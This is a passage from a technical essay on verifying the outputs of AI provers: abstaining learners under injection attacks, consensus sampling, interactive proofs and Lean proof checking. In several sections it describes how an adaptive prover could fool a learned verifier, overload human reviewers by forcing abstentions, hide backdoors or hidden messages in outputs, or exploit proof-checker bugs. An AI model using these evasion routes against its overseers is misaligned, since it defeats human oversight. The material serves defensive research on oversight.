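If the clean distribution is unknown, the learner can't simply estimate it from past cases, because the adversary may have injected most of them. Goel and colleagues gave algorithms for classes with a VC dimension of 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, found mistakes in the original argument for classes with a VC dimension of 1.

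The original proof assumed that every mistake would settle many disputed past cases. Heinzler showed that this assumption fails even for a simple cutoff. After enough negative examples, the original algorithm would predict "positive" on every disputed case, and its mistakes would not reduce the number in dispute. Heinzler's version answers a disputed case only with the label given by a fixed reference rule, and only if a mistake would settle enough past cases. Heinzler also repaired the proof of the limit on how many clean cases an adversary can make the learner decline. With these changes, the limits are about 300 mistakes and an average of 300 clean abstentions in 10,000 cases. Goel and colleagues adopted the corrected algorithm in a later version of their paper.

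Blanchard and colleagues determined the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions on clean cases for all classes with finite VC dimension d, provided the adversary chooses its injections before the stream begins. Up to constant factors, a learner can limit its mistakes over T cases to T^α if it accepts d·T^(1−α) abstentions on clean cases, for any 0 ≤ α < 1. For some classes, no learner can do better. Choosing α to make the two bounds equal gives about √(dT) of each. A simpler version of the algorithm has explicit constants. With d = 10 and a million cases, it makes at most about 10,900 mistakes and abstains on at most about 39,000 clean cases on average.

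The lower bound uses a stream made of several blocks, each with its own distribution. One block is clean, but the learner can't identify it. Every block contains many cases on which any answer has a substantial chance of being wrong. To avoid this risk, the learner has to abstain in every block, including the clean one.

A prover that responds to verdicts chooses its injections during the stream. Blanchard and colleagues prove nearly the same trade-off here, but only for some classes and with much larger extra terms. For linear rules with p features, the extra term in the limit on mistakes is p⁵ · (ln T)⁵, up to a constant. With two features and a million cases, that is about 16 million, more than the number of cases. Unless the constant is very small, the limit is uninformative for streams of this length.

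### What the theorems require of a verifier

All these guarantees require a fixed rule that determines which solutions are correct. The learner must know a class of rules that contains it and be able to search that class, which must be simple enough for the available data. The user must also either wait for a batch or find out later which verdicts were wrong.

| Premise | Code | Proofs in prose | Open-ended arguments |
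|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule decides what is correct | Yes, with a complete specification | Mostly, though graders disagree about gaps | Usually not |
| The rule belongs to a known, simple class | Only for narrow properties | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The learner can search the class | For small classes | For small classes | For small classes |
| The user can wait for a batch | Often | Often | Often, but not in live conversation |
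| Accepted mistakes come to light | Sometimes, through tests or crashes | Rarely without an expert | Rarely |

The requirement that the class be simple is the hardest to meet, as it was for El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner. If the class contained every rule that a large neural network can represent, one rule might agree with h on every graded example and disagree with it on every new case. Rejectron would then decline the whole batch in its first round.

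A linear rule on a language model's internal activations is much simpler, but with 4,000 activations its VC dimension is 4,001, and achieving an error limit of 2% would take about 600 million graded examples. Correctness is also unlikely to be an exact linear function of the activations. If the best linear rule were wrong on 5% of solutions, Rejectron's limits would allow errors on up to 73% of test cases and any number of abstentions.

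Code comes closest to meeting the assumptions. Suppose a patch is acceptable exactly when it passes some unknown subset of 20 automatic checks. The class of such rules has a VC dimension of 20, and a slow but reliable test suite could label 100,000 patches without human work. The error limit would then be about 8.4%. However, a patch with a fault that none of the 20 checks can detect would break the assumption, and a prover trained against the checks would learn to produce such faults.

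The sequential model can also suit code. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and starts work on that branch early. The real outcome arrives soon afterwards, so every prediction gets a label. A verifier could similarly accept a patch provisionally while slow tests run, as long as a mistake does no lasting harm before the results arrive.

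Exact checkers already exist for formal proofs, so these theorems would mainly be useful for proofs in prose. A contest or a training run can often wait for a batch of such proofs, but the lack of a known, simple class remains an obstacle. For open-ended arguments, such as a case for a policy, competent judges often disagree about the label, and the bounds for noisy labels are then too weak to offer useful protection.

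A user can still compare each batch with the calibration solutions when the premises fail. If a prover starts building the overlooked division by zero into most of its solutions, a model trained to tell old solutions from new ones might detect the pattern without new grades. But the user would have no guarantee, and the method could miss a prover that used the flaw sparingly. Even when every premise holds, Rejectron with a 2% limit can accept a batch in which one solution in 100 contains the flaw.

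## Whether abstention can replace worst-case robustness

A verifier is robust in the worst case if it gives the right verdict on every input, including inputs written to deceive it. Nobody has built such a verifier from a learned model. The hope behind abstention is that a fallible verifier can do the same job by declining the cases it would get wrong. Against an adaptive prover, this requires four things:

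1. The verifier's mistakes fall where it is uncertain.
2. This stays true when a prover optimises against the uncertainty signal.
3. The share of abstentions stays affordable.
4. Whoever receives the abstained cases judges them reliably.

### Mistakes where the verifier is uncertain

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) argues that the inputs a classifier is unsure about are also the most exposed to attack. Many of them lie close to the boundary between two labels, where a small change can switch the label. Confidence scores are often informative in practice too. The Qwen model that checked its own answers to school science questions could answer 46% of the questions at a 10% error rate.

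A verifier with blind spots can still earn a certificate, which requires only that mistakes above the threshold be rare. If the prover is honest and only one in 1,000 of its solutions falls in a blind spot, the verifier can still meet a 2% target. A user can look for blind spots by grading a sample. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the Sonnet answers that Haiku accepted were right less often than the ones it withheld.

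### Detecting an attack and resisting it

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the option to abstain gives only a limited advantage against small alterations to an input. Many researchers have assumed that noticing a manipulated input is easier than classifying it correctly. An attacker facing a verifier that can abstain must get a confident verdict for a wrong solution, which sounds harder than getting a wrong verdict from a verifier that always answers.

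Tramèr calls a classifier that may decline a detector. It is robust at distance ε on a given case if it labels the original input correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or declines. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that always answers and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
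2. If it declines, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector does label, and return that label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an adversary has moved an input x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. The search for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector labels will succeed, because x is one. Any input it finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x, where the detector never gives a wrong label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect two errors in a message can correct one.

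If the detector fails on a share β of cases, the classifier fails on at most the same share. With a neural network, the search would usually take far too long to be a practical way to build classifiers. But it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a slow detector that is robust at ε. Leaving computing time aside, the option to decline therefore only doubles the distance a method can withstand.

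Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The results for one CIFAR-10 detector implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks that reduced the best known classifier to 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks not designed to defeat them, and stronger attacks later broke a number of them. Among methods whose reported figures are mathematically guaranteed, the best detector and the best classifier at half the distance were within about two percentage points of each other.

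### Escaping the reduction by declining more

Tramèr counts a declined ordinary case as an error. This rules out a detector that declines everything, but it also makes the result weak for a verifier with low coverage.

The construction can be adapted to a verifier that only accepts or abstains. The slow classifier answers "correct" if it finds an accepted solution within ε/2 of its input and "wrong" if it doesn't. It can then err only on correct solutions that the verifier doesn't accept and on wrong solutions that the verifier would accept after some allowed change.

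The verifier in the running example accepts 75% of right solutions, and 80% of all solutions are right. If no allowed change gets a wrong solution accepted, the slow classifier errs on at most 20% of all solutions. Calling every solution "correct" also gives a 20% error rate, and no attack can increase it. If the verifier instead accepted 95% of right solutions, the slow classifier's error rate would be at most 4%, which would be remarkable. So a verifier can be robust without implying a breakthrough if it gives up enough coverage.

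Like the methods for bounded changes, the reduction assumes that an altered input keeps its label and stays close to the original, so it does not directly apply to a prover that writes new solutions.

Al Makdah and colleagues proved a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness for binary classifiers. They count an ordinary case as an error if the classifier mislabels it or abstains, but an attacked case only if the classifier mislabels it. If the boundary between the labels stays fixed, enlarging the abstention region raises the error on ordinary cases and lowers it on attacked ones, however the user chooses the region.

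This follows from counting. Suppose the larger region makes the classifier abstain on 100 of 1,000 ordinary cases, all of which it used to label correctly, and on 90 of 1,000 attacked cases, all of which it used to mislabel. Error on ordinary cases rises by 10 percentage points, and error under attack falls by 9. Abstaining on an ordinary case that the classifier used to mislabel does not reduce error, because that abstention also counts as an error. The theorem therefore depends partly on how errors are defined, and it does not show whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

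The theorem also compares the two regions under the same attack. An attacker who knows about the larger region can look for mistakes outside it, and the user may lose coverage and gain nothing. This is the main weakness of abstention against an adaptive prover. Raising the threshold helps only if wrong solutions with very high scores are hard to find. In Balaji's tests, picking the best of 32 draws pushed the error among accepted solutions above the target in three of four cases.

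Keeping the score secret makes such solutions harder to find, but a prover can still learn to find them from the verifier's verdicts or by training against a similar verifier.

### Forcing the verifier to abstain

An attacker can also try to make the verifier abstain on cases it would normally decide. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) accounts for this when training a classifier that can abstain. The attacker may alter each training input within a fixed distance and picks the alteration that gives the highest loss. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention, as in Chow's rule, so an attacker that can't cause a wrong answer can still try to cause an abstention. Training minimises the loss under these worst-case alterations.

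A prover may benefit from triggering abstentions if the reviewers are easier to fool than the verifier, or if a long queue makes them careless. A competitor might trigger them to slow the service down. Most provers arguably have no such motive, because a delay does not help them get a solution accepted. A developer can discourage abstentions by treating them as failures when training a prover, but this rewards solutions that the verifier confidently accepts, including those in its blind spots. Abstentions can also rise without any attack, because a developer who moves on to harder problems will get more uncertain verdicts.

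Suppose a verifier receives 10,000 solutions and experts spend ten minutes on each one it abstains on. At 20% abstention, the experts review 2,000 solutions in 333 hours. If a prover raises abstention to 80%, they review 8,000 in 1,333 hours. Reviewing all 10,000 without a verifier would take 1,667 hours, so at 80% abstention the verifier saves only a fifth of the work.

If the experts have only the original 333 hours, they can spend 2.5 minutes on each declined solution. The table assumes that 1% of the solutions the verifier accepts are wrong, and that the experts wrongly approve 2% of the solutions they review at ten minutes each and 10% at 2.5 minutes each.

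| | 20% abstention | 80% abstention, more hours | 80% abstention, same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions for review | 2,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Hours of review | 333 | 1,333 | 333 |
| Mistakes the verifier accepts | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistakes the experts approve | 40 | 160 | 800 |
| Total mistakes | 120 | 180 | 820 |

The verifier accepts fewer mistakes in both attacked cases, and its selective error stays at 1%. Someone monitoring only the verifier would see an improvement while the whole system got worse.

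At the prices used earlier for Chow's rule, $20 for an expert's check and $1,000 for a wrong acceptance, 6,000 extra abstentions cost $120,000, as much as 120 wrong acceptances. The prover might spend very little to write 6,000 solutions that look doubtful.

The user can limit how many reviews each submitter gets or charge for them. This works if the user can tell submitters apart, because an attacker then uses up only its own allowance. If everyone shares one queue, a limit of 2,000 reviews leaves 6,000 solutions without an answer, including some correct ones from honest provers.

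### The reviewer at the end of the queue

The argument for relying on a reviewer is that an expert can spend more time on a solution than the verifier did, look things up and ask questions. The prover has probably never trained against that expert. Since the verifier has already decided the easy cases, the expert can also concentrate on the rest.

The cases on which a verifier abstains are the hard ones, and they may come with persuasive arguments. Zhang and colleagues review several studies of this problem. In one, explanations from a language model helped people check facts faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. In another, people questioned a single adviser who had been told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. They judged less accurately than people who heard two advisers argue for opposing answers, and many of their mistakes happened because the adviser obscured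 the relevant evidence.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing one long review with a series of small checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim. They allow for human error, so adding checks catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, and a reviewer passes a true claim 98% of the time. After seven checks, a false claim has at most a 0.8% chance of surviving and a true claim has an 87% chance. After 14 checks, those chances fall to at most 0.006% and 75%. Tired reviewers pass more false claims and reject more true ones.

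In a matrix multiplication example from Zhang and colleagues, five small random checks met the error targets, while doing the whole multiplication with the same effort did not. The researchers assumed how demanding each task was and tested no people, so the example shows only that small checks could help. Splitting up the work failed in an earlier experiment, where each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgements of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

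If the reviewer is a stronger model instead, the same questions apply to it. It can abstain too, but somebody eventually has to judge the remaining cases or leave them unanswered. Abstention reduces how many cases need a robust judge, but it doesn't provide one.

### Consensus among several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method whose guarantee needs neither calibration data nor exchangeable cases. It combines k models that answer the same prompt and assumes that at least s of them are safe, meaning very unlikely to produce a harmful output. The user doesn't have to know which ones are safe, or even define what counts as harmful. The method runs for up to R rounds:

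1. Pick one of the models at random and have it write an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Return the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

If no round returns an output, the system abstains. The idea is that an output is suspicious if one model is much more likely to write it than the others are.

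Suppose two of three models are safe and would each write a particular program with a hidden backdoor with a probability of one in a million, while the third writes it half the time. The program comes up in about a sixth of rounds, but the method returns it in only about six in a million of those rounds. The chance of returning it in any one round is therefore about one in a million, the same as a safe model's chance of writing it.

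The probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, for every prompt and whatever the other models do. In a talk with the same title, Kalai (2025) explained that the method is useful only where safe models have an extremely low risk. If a model has a 5% chance of producing a harmful output in response to a manipulative prompt, multiplying that by ten gives a bound of 50%, which is useless.

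The drawback is again abstention, which depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities they assign. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 20%, a system that runs R rounds abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for ten rounds and 5% for 29. More rounds reduce abstention but weaken the safety bound.

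Kalai and colleagues tested this on images. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from the same image model, and the third used that model to hide a made-up credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such pictures on 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round of sampling and on none with four rounds. The two safe sources were identical, which is the easiest case. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of harmful outputs could still be as high as 12%.

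Long texts are much harder, because two honest models can assign different probabilities to the same wording. In the earlier example, a 5% difference in probability on each of 500 words made one model 40 billion times as likely as another to write the same text. Kalai and colleagues say that the overlap between ordinary language models can shrink exponentially with the length of the output, and they mostly leave ways of increasing that overlap to future work.

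*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the method for abstaining too often and notes that unsafe models can jointly assign very low probabilities to safe outputs, so that harmful ones make up a larger share of the outputs that are returned. This doesn't contradict Kalai and colleagues' theorem, which bounds the probability that an output is both harmful and returned. That probability corresponds to joint error, and selective error can be higher.

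The proposed alternative never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it returns one of the outputs it rejected. The safety proof treats the chance of this as negligible, but if each round has a 1% chance of success, all ten rounds fail about 90% of the time. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the models disagree, which is when the original method would have abstained.

Consensus sampling controls how a solution is generated and needs the probability of each output, so it doesn't suit a user who receives finished text from an outside prover. The user could instead apply it to judges' verdicts. Overlap is then much less of a problem, because there are only two possible outputs, but the main risk becomes judges making the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong mathematics answers got past at least six of eight judges. Suppose each judge always gives the same verdict on a given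 answer, and the user assumes that five of the eight are safe. A wrong answer that six judges accept then has a 60% chance of passing in each round, and will almost certainly pass at least once in five rounds.

Assuming that only two judges are safe would block that answer, since at least seven would have to accept it. But two faulty judges that always answer "wrong" could then stop the system from accepting any solution. Kalai and colleagues can guarantee a limit on abstention only when most of the models are safe.

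### Checkers that don't need to trust the prover

A sound checker instead requires the prover to supply evidence that it could not produce for a false claim, except with a small known probability. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard example. A prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it picked.

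If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one the shuffled copy came from. If they are the same, the copy gives no clue, and the prover can only guess. A false claim has about a one in eight million chance of surviving 23 rounds, however clever the prover is. This guarantee requires no calibration set, and it holds even if the prover has trained against the verifier.

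Amit and colleagues introduced self-proving models in 2024. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a self-proving model is a trained model that has to convince a fixed, hand-written verifier of each answer it gives. Its success rate is an average, so it may prove fewer answers if the questions change, and the user will then have to abstain more often. The change doesn't make false answers easier to prove, whereas it could raise the error rate among accepted answers if the user relied on a calibrated threshold instead.

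Such checkers can still have low coverage. Shu and colleagues tested models on 100 tasks that each required convincing a sound verifier of a true claim. GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the verifier on 62 tasks on average. It succeeded on 21 of the 40 tasks that required a conversation with the verifier, and on 16 of the 24 that used practical tools such as Lean. In eight of the conversational tasks it found the right method but failed for other reasons, such as mishandling the protocol or running out of time.

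### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

A small core program called the kernel does Lean's checking. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had checked four things:

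- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof. They ran on an exported copy that could not execute any code, so a malicious program hidden in the source could not have interfered.

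*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. This verification did not require anyone to trust Claude or follow its reasoning. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof for readers. Its version of November 22, a day after the certification, still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians could accept the proof before they had a complete readable account of it.

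A learned verifier would have had to estimate how likely such a text was to be right, with no comparable proofs to calibrate on.

### Bugs in the checker

A proof checker is also a program, so a prover can search it for bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The proof, which Kumar produced with help from AI, exploited an error in Lean's kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the false proof also passed a week-old version of a separate checker, nanoda, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report that isolated the kernel error.

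People disagree about how much a second checker helps. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) mentions no known case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. De Moura replies that it took two separate bugs for both programs to accept the false proof, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

The stronger response is to prove that the checker is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a new checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The software that compiles con-leche could still have bugs, so its developers also wrote a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to have the same bugs. Both versions were among the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

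Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that AI models became very good at finding kernel bugs in 2026, but knows of no case in which a model exploited one without being asked to. Even if one did, the situation would be better than with a learned verifier. A kernel bug is a definite error that programmers can fix, and they can then recheck every old proof. Nobody knows how to prove that a language model has no blind spots left.

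### Claims with no formal statement

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the user meant. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

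Some statements are long. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. If a model writes those definitions, a person or a learned verifier has to judge whether they are right, and a blind spot in that judgement can let a false claim through. But there is usually far less to check in the statement than in the proof. Experts settled the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before any proof existed.

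Outside mathematics, users can often state only part of what they want. A programmer can specify that a program sorts a list or never reads outside its own memory, but not that customers will find it convenient. A checker can confirm that a medical diagnosis follows from the recorded findings, but the findings may be wrong. The quality of an essay and the merits of a policy have no agreed definition to formalise, and Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value from their theorem. A user also can't easily specify that a picture contains no hidden message, because the message could be in any code. Consensus sampling was designed for harms of this kind, but it needs safe models that overlap.

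Proofs in prose fall in between. A system could translate each one into Lean, accept the proof if the translation passes, and abstain otherwise. A failed translation would only reduce coverage. But a model that translates a student's proof might repair a gap in it, and Lean would accept the result. The theorem would be true, but the student's argument could still be wrong.
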